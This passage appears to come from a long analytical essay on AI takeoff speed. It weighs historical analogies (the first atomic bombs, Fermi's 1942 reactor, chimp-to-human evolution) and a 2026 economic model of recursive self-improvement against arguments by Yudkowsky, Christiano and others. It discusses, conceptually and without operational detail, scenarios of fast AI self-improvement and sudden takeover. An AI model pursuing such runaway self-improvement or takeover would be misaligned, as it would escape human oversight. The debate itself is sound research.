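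The first bombs used this energy inefficiently. Wellerstein calculates that only about 1.3% of the Hiroshima bomb's 64 kg of uranium underwent fission. The Nagasaki bomb fissioned about 15% of its 6.2 kg of plutonium, but it needed tons of other apparatus. These figures are hard to reconcile with a claim by one reader of the 2021 transcripts that the first nuclear weapons were close to the physical optimum because the mathematics came before the engineering, whereas steam engines came more than a century before the theory that explained them. According to Grace's *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (2015), the best weapons were 5 million times as potent as TNT by 1960, about ten doublings in the fifteen years after the first bombs.

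Like the Wright Flyer, the first atomic bomb was a poor first version, but nuclear reactions release so much more energy than chemical ones that it was still thousands of times as powerful as the same weight of TNT.

### Could the first bomb have been feeble?

Grace did not think the first nuclear weapons could have been about as weak as chemical ones and then improved quickly, because there is no explosion below the critical mass, and the explosion above it is already large.

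A commenter on her post disputed this. Bombs can "fizzle" when the reaction starts too early and blows the material apart before much of it has split. The United States also later built the Davy Crockett, a small battlefield weapon with a yield equal to about 10 tons of TNT. The commenter suggested that nobody built such a small weapon before 1945 because fissile material was extremely scarce, a full bomb was not much harder to make, and the military wanted big explosions.

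Another reader answered that the Davy Crockett was also very light, so its energy per kilogram was much closer to that of other nuclear weapons. Wellerstein quotes the weapon designer Theodore Taylor, who put the least efficient pure fission warheads at about 0.0005 kilotons per kilogram. That is 500 times as potent as TNT and roughly eight doublings beyond anything available in 1940, which would have taken more than 4,000 years at the old rate. The earlier commenter is right that small nuclear explosions were possible, but even the least efficient warheads ever built would have been a huge jump in energy per weight.

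### Cost per ton of explosive

AI Impacts also tried to compare what the explosions cost. Its imaginary gun example gave a reason to expect smooth progress on this measure even if explosive power jumped. The figures below are in 2014 dollars.

| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,500 |
| Nuclear bombs to 1946, cost of making one more | $16,800 |
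| Nuclear bombs to 1946, including the whole project | $111,000 |
| 3,000 nuclear weapons in a US plan of 2013 | $400 |

The whole-project figure comes from dividing about $20 billion by nine bombs of about 20 kilotons each. By 1946, nuclear explosive power was no cheaper than TNT and may have been ten times as expensive. AI Impacts concluded that it was unclear whether the bomb improved cost-effectiveness.

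The data are very thin. The cost of one more bomb comes from an anecdote in which the pilot of the Nagasaki plane, asked by an admiral what his bomb had cost, guessed $25 million. The conventional prices cover only the explosive, without the casing or fuse, and there are too few of them to show a trend. The $400 figure is also rough, because some of the weapons in the plan were refurbished old ones. If these numbers are even approximately right, though, nuclear explosives became much cheaper than TNT at some point after 1945, and their arrival alone did not bring the saving.

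Grace suggested that the early cost was high because the United States was at war and would pay to get the bomb sooner, up to the point where the bomb was only about as good value as ordinary weapons. It tried several methods of enriching uranium (raising its share of uranium-235) at the same time, which took about half the project's money, and other countries later built their bombs for much less. She called her guesses speculative. If she is right, the bomb could have been better value than ordinary weapons from the start, and the lack of a jump in cost reflects the Americans' hurry.

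Explosive energy also does less damage per ton in one large bomb than in many small ones. The area a blast flattens grows roughly with the two-thirds power of its energy, so a thousand times the energy flattens only about a hundred times the area. Comparing costs per ton therefore overstates the nuclear bomb's cost-effectiveness, unless the comparison includes the aircraft and crews needed to deliver the ordinary bombs.

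### Hiroshima and Tokyo

Five months before Hiroshima, American bombers burned down much of eastern Tokyo in one night.

| | Tokyo, 9–10 March 1945 | Hiroshima, 6 August 1945 |
|---|---|---|
| Bombers that attacked | 279 | 1 |
| Weight of bombs | About 1,700 tons | Under 5 tons |
| Area destroyed | About 16 square miles | Under 5 square miles |
| Deaths | About 100,000 | 70,000 to 140,000 by the end of the year |

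The atomic bomb did not clearly set a record for the destruction caused by a single raid, though the death tolls are uncertain and Hiroshima was a much smaller city than Tokyo, so a raid there could kill fewer people. By August 1945, American bombers had already burned more than sixty Japanese cities.

The atomic bomb increased how much damage one aircraft could do. Each bomber over Tokyo destroyed about 0.06 square miles on average, while the one that bombed Hiroshima destroyed about eighty times as much. The US government's Strategic Bombing Survey estimated in 1946 that matching the damage at Hiroshima would have taken 220 bombers with ordinary weapons. The United States could already send 300 bombers to one city, so the atomic bomb greatly reduced the number of planes and crews it needed but did not let it do anything it couldn't have done a month earlier.

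Christiano's claim about precursors holds on this measure. Fleets of bombers carrying incendiaries could already do practically the same damage to a city, though at a much higher price. But this precursor came from a different line of technology, so someone who tracked only explosives would have missed it.

### Surrender and the years after

Japan announced its surrender on 15 August, nine days after Hiroshima, and historians disagree about how much the bombs contributed. The Soviet Union declared war on Japan on 8 August, the day before the Nagasaki bomb, ending Japanese hopes that Moscow would help negotiate a peace. Tsuyoshi Hasegawa, in *Racing the Enemy* (2005), argued that the Soviet attack influenced Japan's leaders more than the bombs did. Sadao Asada argued that the shock of the bomb allowed those who wanted peace to prevail. The two events came so close together that their effects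 are hard to separate.

The longer-term effect is clearer, but it took years. HistoryNet, a popular history site, dates the revolution in strategic warfare to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but connects the arms race that followed with the intercontinental missile, which did not exist until 1957. By the end of its 1946 tests, the United States had built only nine bombs and exploded five of them, leaving four. It was the only country with nuclear weapons until the Soviet test of August 1949, but in those four years it did not dislodge the Soviet Union from Eastern Europe or prevent the blockade of Berlin.

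The United States was at first the only country with the most powerful weapon in history, but this did not give it a decisive strategic advantage. This was partly because it had few bombs, had slow ways to deliver them, and was unwilling to use them again. Someone who fears a sudden AI takeover can reply that software copies itself quickly and may not be reluctant to use its power, but then the danger comes from features that the bomb lacked.

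Bombs also kept getting more powerful. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *An unearthly spectacle* (2021), the 1954 Castle Bravo test yielded 15 megatons, a thousand times the Hiroshima yield, and the Soviet Tsar Bomba yielded 50. Both devices were hydrogen bombs, which get part of their energy from fusing light nuclei. Sempere counted the hydrogen bomb as a second jump in his survey of fifty technologies. A country with a few hundred such weapons and missiles to carry them could destroy another society in an afternoon, which no country could do in 1945.

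### What existed before the first bomb

Nobody built a weaker nuclear weapon before 1945, but most of the knowledge and equipment behind the bomb developed in public or in stages.

In late 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found in Berlin that bombarding uranium with neutrons produced barium, a much lighter element. Lise Meitner and her nephew Otto Frisch explained this as the splitting of the uranium nucleus. Hahn and Strassmann published their results on 6 January 1939. Physicists in several countries took up the subject at once and had published about a hundred papers on fission by the end of the year. In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter, written by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that Germany might develop atomic bombs.

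The letter didn't produce a serious bomb program, partly because most physicists assumed a bomb would need an impractical amount of uranium. In March 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, both refugees working in Birmingham, wrote a memorandum arguing that a small sphere of pure uranium-235 could explode with the force of thousands of tons of TNT. They thought about a kilogram might be enough. That estimate was far too low, but the memorandum changed the question from whether a bomb was possible to whether anyone could separate enough uranium-235. The British set up a committee to investigate and approved a weapons program in August 1941.

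The American effort, the Manhattan Project, started in earnest in 1942. Its scientists started the first experimental reactor in Chicago that December, a larger one at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, in November 1943, and the first full-scale plutonium reactor at Hanford, Washington State, in September 1944. They tested a plutonium bomb in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. At its peak the project employed about 130,000 people. Estimates of its cost range from $20 billion to $26 billion in 2014 dollars, with about 90% spent on factories and fissile material. The bomber that carried the weapons cost more to develop and build than the project did.

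This history fits poorly with Christiano's argument that someone will first build something nearly as valuable for less money. By mid-1944 the United States had spent much of the bomb's eventual cost without producing a weapon. A private investor would have found this hard to accept, but a government at war paid because physicists could calculate the payoff in advance. A project can therefore skip the profitable intermediate stages if its backers are confident enough of the result.

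### How much did scarcity matter?

The commenter on Grace's post suspected that scarce fissile material kept weaker bombs from appearing first. The history of the Manhattan Project gives this some support. The Americans had enough enriched uranium for only one bomb by August 1945, and they dropped it on Hiroshima without testing the design. In 1944 they found that plutonium from their reactors would react too early in the gun-type bomb they had planned, which fires one piece of material into another, and that the bomb would fizzle. They could have accepted a weak weapon, but they spent another year on a harder design that squeezes the plutonium from all sides.

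Each bomb used up material that took months to make, and a weak bomb would have needed nearly as much of it as a strong one, so the Americans had a reason to skip the weak version. Scarcity also made the bomb's arrival more abrupt, because the supply of material could grow for years before any explosion. Plutonium was available in millionths of a gram in 1942, in grams by the spring of 1944 and in kilograms in 1945. Someone who knew these amounts could have estimated the date of the first bomb fairly well, much as the growing range of rockets made the ballistic missile foreseeable.

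The scarcity of fissile material explains much less about the size of the jump. Nobody knew before the end of 1938 that concentrating uranium-235 would matter, and the first test came less than seven years later. Grace pointed out that even if explosives had improved steadily over this whole period, each year would have brought about a thousand years of progress at the earlier rate. If fissile material had been plentiful and engineers had begun with crude bombs as soon as they understood fission, explosive power might have climbed steeply over several years. Only the gap between chemical and nuclear energy explains the size of that increase.

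### Rutherford, Szilard and Fermi

In the 2017 essay where he used Wilbur Wright's "fifty years" remark, Yudkowsky also cited two physicists to show that experts can miss what is near. One was Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus. Yudkowsky wrote that Rutherford called net energy from atomic fission "moonshine" in 1933, and used the remark to illustrate how people judge the future by how hard things are with their present tools.

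The physics blog post *Advent calendar #23* (2011) reprints the report of Rutherford's talk in *The Times* of 12 September 1933. Rutherford was discussing a new machine that fired protons at atoms. He granted that a single collision could release more energy than the proton had supplied, but said that on average the method was a poor and inefficient way to produce energy. He dismissed hopes of drawing useful power from such reactions as "moonshine". He could not have meant fission, which nobody discovered for another five years. According to Europhysics News (2011), his claim is true of a single reaction, but a chain reaction changes the situation.

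So Rutherford was right about his proton beam but wrong about what would follow, which is the mistake Yudkowsky described. The historian John Jenkin argues instead that Rutherford knew neutrons might release nuclear energy and deliberately played down the possibility because he feared a terrible weapon. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* also says that Rutherford understood how much energy the nucleus held and feared its release before people had learned to live in peace. Deliberate concealment is hard to prove, but if Jenkin is right, Rutherford was an expert who kept quiet about a danger he saw.

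Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, was annoyed by the newspaper report. By his later account, he was crossing Southampton Row when he thought of a chain reaction, in which an element that absorbs one neutron gives off two. Historians dispute the exact timing. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, presents this as the moment when one man saw what was coming.

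Szilard foresaw the chain reaction but did not know which element would sustain one. The patent he filed in 1934, and had the authorities keep secret, describes a chain in which carbon and beryllium pass neutrons back and forth, some of them in a doubled form that physicists had never observed. It would not have worked as a bomb and probably not as a reactor. Physicists in 1934 had good reason to ignore the idea. But when the news of fission came, Szilard understood its importance at once, because he had been thinking about the missing element for five years.

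The second expert was Enrico Fermi, who built the first reactor. Early in 1939 the physicist Isidor Rabi asked him about Szilard's worry that uranium might sustain a chain reaction, and Fermi replied "Nuts!" When pressed, he said there was a "remote possibility", which he then put at ten per cent. Rabi answered that ten per cent is not remote if people may die of it. *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse*, a LessWrong essay, quotes the exchange from Richard Rhodes's history of the bomb. Yudkowsky's version, that Fermi was 90% confident a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, is a fair restatement of that estimate.

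But Fermi's ten per cent was a guess, made before anyone had measured whether fission releases spare neutrons, and he was already planning the experiment. Within about two months he, Szilard and a group in Paris had each detected them, and Fermi quickly changed his mind. Yudkowsky also believed that Fermi had said in 1940 that nuclear power might be fifty years away, but he admitted he had lost the source, so this claim is weak evidence.

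These stories are good evidence that leading experts can be wrong about a technology before its key discovery, but weaker evidence that they fail to foresee it afterwards. From 1939, nuclear physicists broadly understood that a bomb might be possible and argued mainly about how much uranium it would need. Secrecy then hid the work from everyone else, and most people learned of the bomb from the headlines about Hiroshima. A government that listened to the right physicists could have had six years' notice.

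### Is general intelligence a new principle?

Nuclear weapons show that a new physical principle can produce an enormous jump. Neither side denied this in 2021, but they disagreed about whether it is evidence about AI.

Rob Bensinger made his case with a thought experiment. Suppose an alien tells someone in 1800 that completely new physics will one day allow bombs that can level cities. How likely is it that the first such bomb would also ignite the atmosphere or destroy the Earth? Bensinger thought that the record of other technologies was nearly useless for answering this, and that even a little uncertain reasoning about physics would be a better guide, as in his argument about ships and bridges. He took the same view of predicting how powerful the first AGI would be.

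Rohin Shah accepted part of this. If one in twenty technologies had made an immediate leap in impact, he would start with a 5% chance for any new one, and learning that it depended on new physics would be a good reason to change that estimate. But he saw no comparable detail about AI. The human brain did not seem to him different in kind from existing neural networks, so he saw no reason to expect AI to pass human level more dramatically than bridges passed the ten-meter mark.

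Bensinger replied that he was relying on a known case, not on unknown physics, since humans can do chemistry and particle physics although evolution never prepared them for either. He compared Shah's use of general rates to standing in a bookshop and worrying that most shops don't sell books. Shah compared his own position to estimating the chance that a stranger named Alice has a fake skeleton hidden in her house. The estimate should be low without any details about her, but rise sharply if she turns out to run a haunted house every Halloween. Shah thought nobody had yet offered comparable evidence for a jump in AI.

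Grace had rejected the comparison in 2015 for a related reason. The jump in explosive power came from moving between two natural energy sources with nothing in between, which she thought had "no obvious analog in AI". She also noted that Yudkowsky's own nuclear analogy was about the sudden change inside a single pile of uranium as it passes its critical size, not the jump in explosive power. Chemical explosives also depend on chain reactions, so a threshold inside the device doesn't explain the jump from TNT to nuclear weapons.

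Gradualists could add that the bomb is a rare exception, that physicists saw it coming after 1939, and that it took a vast project. The first two points are sound, though the second holds only for physicists, not the public. Bensinger answered the third by arguing that the bomb needed scarce materials, many scientists and huge factories because of physical facts about uranium and plutonium. If the physics had been easier, one researcher might have built it quietly, much as Andrew Wiles worked alone for seven years on Fermat's Last Theorem. The size of the Manhattan Project therefore doesn't show that the next dangerous technology must also need a huge project, but it is evidence that putting a powerful idea into practice can take enormous resources, which is a problem for anyone who expects AGI to come from a small team.

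One reader of the transcripts compared the dispute to a question about the Sun. To a gradualist physicist of 1870, the Sun might have looked like a very large ordinary fire. A physicist who expected a leap could have calculated that neither burning nor gravitational collapse would have kept the Sun shining for as long as geologists believed the Earth had existed. Some unknown and much stronger source of energy therefore had to be at work. The reader thought that the abrupt-takeoff side sees the human brain as different in kind from existing AI, as the Sun is from a fire, while gradualists see it as a larger fire. But nobody in the debate had a calculation showing that larger versions of existing AI could not match a brain. The closest equivalent on Yudkowsky's side was the gap between humans and chimpanzees.

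## The first nuclear reactor as a model of self-improving AI

Yudkowsky's one piece of arithmetic from nuclear physics concerned reactors rather than bombs. He said there is a "very huge gap in output behavior" between a multiplication factor (k) of 0.999 and one of 1.001. Enrico Fermi's team built the first critical pile, as physicists then called a reactor, in Chicago in 1942. In a related remark, Yudkowsky said that this pile had an almost critical predecessor only an hour before.

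### Below one and above one

Uranium always releases a few neutrons because nuclei occasionally split spontaneously. If k is 0.99, a hundred of these neutrons lead to 99 in the next generation, about 98 in the one after, and so on until none remain. Each of these initial neutrons therefore leads to 1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k) neutrons in total, including itself.

| k | Total neutrons from each source neutron |
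|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 |
| 1 | No limit; the count grows by the same amount each generation |
| 1.001 | No limit; the count doubles about every 700 generations |

Yudkowsky's two values of k differ by 0.2%. Over 10,000 generations, a k of 1.001 multiplies the number of neutrons by about 22,000, while a k of 0.999 divides it by about the same amount.

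In a graphite pile, a generation of neutrons lasts about a thousandth of a second. If each generation were 1.001 times as large as the last, the reaction would double every 0.7 seconds and grow a trillionfold in under half a minute, too fast for anyone to control by hand.

Delayed neutrons prevent this. When a uranium-235 nucleus splits, almost all the new neutrons come out at once and are called prompt neutrons, but the fragments emit about 0.65% of the total between a fraction of a second and about a minute later. These late neutrons lengthen the average generation to nearly a tenth of a second. As long as k exceeds 1 by less than 0.65%, the chain cannot keep growing without them, so their delay limits how fast it grows. At a k of 1.001, the reaction takes most of a minute to double. If k exceeds 1 by more than 0.65%, the prompt neutrons can sustain the chain alone, and growth becomes as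 fast as in the first calculation.

### Chicago, December 1942

Fermi's team built the pile in a squash court under the stands of Stagg Field, the University of Chicago's football ground. They stacked graphite bricks in layers, with lumps of uranium in every second layer. Graphite slows neutrons down, and slow neutrons split uranium-235 more easily. The pile lost neutrons through its surface, but the share it lost shrank as it grew, so k rose.

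Argonne National Laboratory counts this as the 31st experimental pile. The earlier ones were too small to sustain a reaction, but they let the team estimate k for an infinitely large pile of each material. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the U.S. Government's official account of the bomb project, gives these estimates as 1.07 for the best material and 1.04 and 1.03 for the other two. The estimates were too low, and the actual pile became critical at three-quarters of the height that the most cautious ones required.

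The team expected this early arrival because they had been measuring the pile as it grew. Each night they left a piece of indium foil near the center, and in the morning they measured how radioactive the neutrons had made it. In theory this radioactivity becomes infinite at the critical size, but it is hard to tell from a steepening curve where that will happen. The team therefore divided the square of the pile's effective radius by the radioactivity. This ratio falls to zero at the critical size, so they could extend a plot of it to zero to find the layer at which the pile would become critical.

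Work on the pile began on 16 November, and tests in the early afternoon of 1 December showed that it was close to critical size. According to Atomic Archive's *Computations Forecast Success*, Walter Zinn and Herbert Anderson measured the pile after the last layer went on that day. The pile was now big enough to sustain a chain reaction, and only strips of cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, prevented one. In Washington, officials were already negotiating with the company DuPont over a $350 million plutonium plant that depended on the unproven pile.

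The next day George Weil drew out the last control rod in steps. According to OSTI, the US Department of Energy's scientific information office, an automatic rod set to trigger at too low a level slammed into the pile during the morning, and Fermi called a break for lunch. In the afternoon he told the physicist Arthur Compton the next step would make the reaction self-sustaining, and made some final calculations on his slide rule. The pile became critical at 3:25 p.m.

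With every absorber out, the reactor's multiplication factor, k, was only about 1.0006, less than a tenth of the way from 1 to the point where delayed neutrons no longer slow the reaction's growth. With one rod pulled a centimeter past the critical position, the reaction took about four hours to double.

### A sharp threshold with a warning

Yudkowsky's "one hour" fairly describes the last movements of the control rod. But the neutron multiplication factor, k, had been rising for two weeks as the team added layers to the pile, and they had spent months before that working on smaller piles and better materials.

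The thirty earlier piles support Yudkowsky's wider claim. They contained nearly all the technology of the last one, but none could sustain a chain reaction, and they produced nothing useful except data. An observer who tracked only power output would have seen no progress until 2 December, when the last pile produced half a watt.

Fermi's pile could have gone much higher than that half watt, but he kept it down, whereas the feeble Wright Flyer flew at the limit of its engine. On 12 December the team took the pile to 200 watts and stopped there because of the radiation danger to people in and around the building. Since people deliberately held the output down, its low level doesn't suggest that a self-improving AI would also start out weak.

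Gradualists can point to the neutron count, which rose without jumps and let the team predict when the reactor would reach the threshold. But the team could make that prediction only because physicists already knew that the threshold was at exactly k = 1 and how the count should behave near it. The team also had the help of delayed neutrons, which come from uranium's fission fragments and are not a feature of thresholds in general.

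*Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, makes the same comparison. Adding a little uranium moves k smoothly past 1 without changing anything about the individual neutrons, but the result is completely different. The page acknowledges that nobody knows where the thresholds for AI are, or how close current systems are to them. It calls a fast takeoff likely but says the book's main argument requires only that AI keep improving until it surpasses people.

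### What does AI lose?

A chain reaction below the critical threshold dies out because neutrons escape or hit nuclei that do not split. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander objected that intelligence is not lost in this way. He argued that an AI that finds a way to improve itself keeps the improvement, so any AI that can do this consistently is "critical" in some sense.

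Alexander imagined that Elon Musk becomes immortal, replaces his brain with an editable computer of the same ability, and works on improving it. In his example, the first breakthrough takes a year and adds one IQ point. The second might take longer, because Musk has already found the easiest improvement, or less time, because he is now slightly smarter. Either way, he eventually makes a great deal of progress. Alexander thought it made more sense to ask whether breakthroughs speed up or slow down than whether AI is above or below some critical point.

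Christiano held a similar view about a real system, the 2020 language model GPT-3. In an exchange with readers, he suggested that it could eventually improve itself without limit if engineers spent about five person-years preparing it and then gave it enormous computing power. It would be so bad at the work that the process might take billions of years. On this account, AI had already crossed the threshold for unlimited self-improvement by 2021, and a smarter model would only improve itself faster.

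But Christiano assumed perfectly reliable hardware, which weakens Alexander's objection. In reality, GPT-3's machines would break down much faster than it could repair them. These breakdowns are comparable to lost neutrons, but human engineers currently do the repairs. For AI that works alongside people, the more important counterpart to lost neutrons is the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. The gains remain, but each one may contribute less to finding the next.

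### Days or years

Christiano expected a weaker system to start improving itself earlier, but more slowly. Alexander took him to mean that the loop had already begun with Codex, an OpenAI program that writes code. He thought anyone who expected a sudden change of speed after such a gradual start needed positive evidence for it.

Yudkowsky did not dispute the order, but he thought the interval might be a month or even an hour. The interval in the Chicago pile was short partly because neutron generations are short. A round of AI improvement takes as long as the research, experiments and training behind it, which in 2021 meant months. Yudkowsky expected rounds to get shorter once AI did the work, so the pile does not show how long the interval would be for AI.

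Yudkowsky also said that Christiano's claim did not match how simple mathematical models of self-improvement behave. Economists have since built such models, which can be used to check Yudkowsky's objection.

### An estimate from 2026

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asked whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no growth in human researchers, chips or other outside inputs. Their measure of the feedback, which combines several effects, has a threshold at 1. Above 1, each gain in AI's algorithms makes the next proportional gain come sooner. Below 1, gains continue but come more and more slowly. In a nuclear reactor, by contrast, a reaction below the threshold dies out unless new neutrons keep arriving.

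Yudkowsky's two numbers behave differently here too. In the simplest version of the model, with the strength of the feedback fixed at 0.999, the growth rate falls by 0.7% by the time algorithms are a thousand times as efficient. At 1.001, it rises by 0.7%. If efficiency starts out doubling every year, a strength of 1.001 leads to an intelligence explosion after about 1,400 years, and a strength of 1.5 after about three. If the strength crossed the threshold slowly, the effect on growth would therefore be nearly invisible. Yudkowsky could still be right about a jump, but only if the strength rose quickly, for example because somebody found a missing piece.

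The estimate of the current strength has three parts.

1. **Research to algorithms.** Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been roughly tripling each year, so the authors assume that tripling the effort eventually triples the efficiency.
2. **Algorithms to capability.** Tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many AI tests into one number.
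3. **Capability to research.** Nobody has measured directly how much each extra ECI point adds to research effort.

The feedback sustains itself if those seven points triple research effort again, which requires each point to raise it by about 15%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, so upgrading from one to the other would have to make the company's whole research effort about 15% more productive.

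Cunningham and colleagues estimated the real figure by starting from February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding tool Claude Code and studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. The best Claude model at that time scored 16 points below Opus 4.8. Anthropic staff have since reported that AI makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded, which is below the threshold.

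At 9% a point, the strength of the feedback is about 0.6, and the neutron formula again gives 1/(1 − 0.6), or 2.5. Under the paper's equations, this is the exponent on human research effort, so a one-time tripling of that effort would eventually make algorithms about 15.6 times (3 to the power 2.5) as efficient as they would otherwise have been. AI would amplify human effort, much as a pile below the critical size amplifies the neutrons fed into it.

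The paper calls the calculation very rough, and small changes can reverse its result. It says the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and people's time is only one of the inputs to research, so the true value may be well below 9%. The staff were also describing Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points come from a different model. But 9% is an average over more than a year. If productivity doubled over the last four points alone, each of those points corresponds to a 19% gain.

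The 15% threshold is no more certain. One cited estimate puts growth in algorithmic efficiency at tenfold a year instead of threefold. With the same growth in research effort, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and the current feedback would already be above it. However, research effort may now be growing much faster, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing spent on running AI coding systems had grown a hundredfold in six months.

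The authors expect the feedback to strengthen as AI improves, but they also describe ways it could weaken. More AI researchers may not help much without more chips for experiments, and AI may exhaust the easy improvements. In a test by the research organization METR, AI agents trying to speed up the training of a small language model found cheap gains at first. Their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending per run, while spending on human researchers kept producing gains. Feedback above 1 could therefore speed up progress for a while and then fade.

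AI could also become very good at improving algorithms without becoming much better at most other work. Christiano's test, which uses world output, would then miss the acceleration inside the laboratories, as Yudkowsky had warned. The estimate also leaves out a slower loop in which better AI earns money that pays for more chips. This loop could keep progress accelerating even if better algorithms alone could not, but only as fast as companies can raise money and build chips.

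Fermi's team could predict which layer would make the reactor critical because they measured the right quantity every day. For AI, the paper asks companies to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between people, data and computing, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. It reports finding no public data on the share of research spending that goes to running AI models, which directly affects the strength of the feedback.

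## Chimps and humans: what was evolution selecting for?

Yudkowsky used the reactor to show that a small change can have a large effect, but he thought the comparison that revealed most about AI was human evolution. Humans and chimpanzees had a common ancestor roughly seven million years ago, which is recent by evolutionary standards, and their brains have much the same parts. Chimpanzees make simple tools, while humans build reactors and fly to the Moon. If a modest change to an ape's brain led to all that, he argued, a modest change to an AI could bring a similarly wide range of abilities. (The debaters often wrote as if chimpanzees had turned into humans. Both descend from the shared ancestor, and chimpanzees serve in the argument as a living stand-in for it.)

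In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander considered what would happen if AI followed evolution's schedule. He matched 500 million years of animal evolution to 67 years of AI research, starting in 1955, which makes seven million years equivalent to about one year. An AI at the level of a chimpanzee probably couldn't double world output, so takeoff would be fast by Christiano's test.

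Alexander called this comparison forced, and the result depends on the starting point. If the starting point is the first life, about four billion years ago, the step from ape to human corresponds to six weeks of AI research. If it is the first primates, about 60 million years ago, the step corresponds to nearly eight years. The short time since the common ancestor is therefore poor evidence about how fast AI will advance. The argument is stronger on how much the change to the brain achieved.

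### The 2013 version: returns on bigger brains

*Intelligence explosion microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) treated human evolution as evidence about the returns on investment in intelligence. Our ancestors' brains grew over millions of years, so their history might show how much smarter that growth made them.

A brain uses a lot of energy, so natural selection enlarges it only while the benefit of each extra gram to an animal's reproduction outweighs the harm from using more energy. If that benefit had fallen quickly as brains grew, growth would soon have stopped. Brains kept growing for a very long time, so Yudkowsky inferred that the benefit of each extra gram had been rising, presumably because the wiring was improving. He rejected the simpler inference that brain size shows how intelligence scales with hardware, because the wiring had changed too.

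Yudkowsky later described this reasoning as using history to put a lower bound on what added investment in intelligence yields. But the benefit to an animal's offspring rose, which is not the same as a rise in ability. Larger groups, better tools or the beginnings of language could have made the same brain more valuable without any improvement in wiring. Luck may also have played a part, because any species that can ask how intelligence evolved must descend from a line in which it did, and that line may have been unusually fortunate. Yudkowsky devoted a section to this problem. Even if he was right about rising returns, they imply acceleration, which can be smooth, and not necessarily a jump.

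### The 2021 version: one change, many abilities

In his commentary on Christiano's essay, Yudkowsky argued from the breadth of human ability. Building a nuclear plant takes physics, chemistry and metallurgy, which none of our distant ancestors practised, so natural selection could not have prepared the brain for each field separately. Selection adds a few genes at a time, and here it added them to an animal whose genes suited an ape's life. If humans became capable in so many fields at once, he reasoned, some fairly small addition must account for all of them.

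On this account, selection for chipping flint and outwitting other people produced a brain that could also do nuclear engineering. Humans still needed inventions such as writing and science, but these required no new brain, so they could spread much faster than genetic change. Yudkowsky concluded that among possible minds there are places where "you move a bump and get a lump of capability out the other side."

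Yudkowsky used this comparison against Christiano's claim that slightly weaker systems have nearly as much effect. In their published discussion, he said that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's technology but less than 10% of its effect on the world. Driving depends mostly on vision and spatial skill, so he asked where to find a primate that could drive a car with only ten times the human accident rate. The 95% is his impression, not a measurement, but his argument requires only that the difference in achievement be much larger than the difference in brains, which nobody in the debate denied.

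### Christiano's reply

Christiano had answered in 2018 that chimpanzee evolution was not mainly selecting for technology, science or the accumulation of culture. He argued that the traits it did select for overlapped with these abilities enough to produce humans eventually, but that fairly simple changes might have made chimpanzees much better at all three.

He gave two reasons why evolution would leave such an opportunity unused. Evolution doesn't favour skills because they will matter to an animal's distant descendants. It also acts mainly on individuals, who gain little from passing knowledge on, even if the practice eventually helps their group dominate the world. He compared this with human technology, where features that nobody is trying to improve often change abruptly. People building AI will be trying to make it more useful, so he expected its usefulness to rise fairly steadily.

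Alexander illustrated the reply with a company that designs better and better products but has never set up a sales department. One day the chief executive notices and creates one, and sales go from almost nothing to millions of units overnight. The company had been building an overhang of unsold products for years, though it seems to have suddenly gained a vast new capability. This can happen only if the chief executive cares oddly little about profit, and AI companies care a great deal about it.

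The reply also suggests that a "chimp-level" AI could be quite useful. Christiano said in an interview that if developers optimize AI for reasoning, reasoning will appear much earlier. Even when their AI was about as far from human level as a chimpanzee is, they would already have developed the abilities that evolution neglected in apes.

Christiano also argued that if his story about selection is probably true, people should expect a sudden rise like ours even if intelligence is not lumpy, so seeing one is only weak evidence for lumpiness. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that general intelligence comes in lumps, and that lumps would certainly have produced the human jump. If Christiano's story has a 50% chance of producing the same jump without lumps, the human case should raise the 10% to at most 18%. If his story has only a 10% chance, the figure could rise to 53%. Yudkowsky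 replied that theories invented to explain away the few awkward cases often don't have a high prior probability. The arithmetic is sound, so the disagreement is about how plausible the story was before anyone used it to explain humans.

### What the existence of humans proves

Yudkowsky accepted that progress should look at least somewhat different when people aim for general ability, because evolution was not selecting for it in chimps or humans. He noted that GPT-3 and MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned many games, had broad but shallow generality. Both were less intelligent than a chimpanzee, but GPT-3 was better than one at a wide range of text problems, and MuZero at a wide range of Atari games. He also thought that *gradient descent*, the method that trains neural networks by many small corrections, followed a somewhat smoother path than evolution had.

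He denied that this made smooth progress the default again. He said evolution did not pass through an animal that generalized 95% as well as humans and had 10% of their impact, and he thought this was because of how that kind of mind works. He called Christiano's expectation that AI would transform the economy before it became as general as a human "asking for a specific miracle."

Humans show that a brain with very wide ability is possible and that evolution could reach one by modifying an ape, but this doesn't settle which kind of mind AI developers will find first. Yudkowsky himself said that useful machines unlike humans might come first and be around for a few years. His confidence also came from other arguments, including ones about thresholds and the slow adoption of new technology. Alexander noticed that Yudkowsky had urged people in 2013 to reason about how AI works instead of trading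 comparisons, yet kept returning to chimpanzees. Alexander came to think that the comparison should carry little weight.

### Could selection have given chimpanzees culture?

Ngo (2020), in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, examined Christiano's reply in more detail and named it the *changing selection pressures* argument. He split it into two questions, giving a 50% chance that simple changes to chimpanzees would make them much better at accumulating culture, and a 30% chance that people will keep pursuing every simple but powerful improvement to AI.

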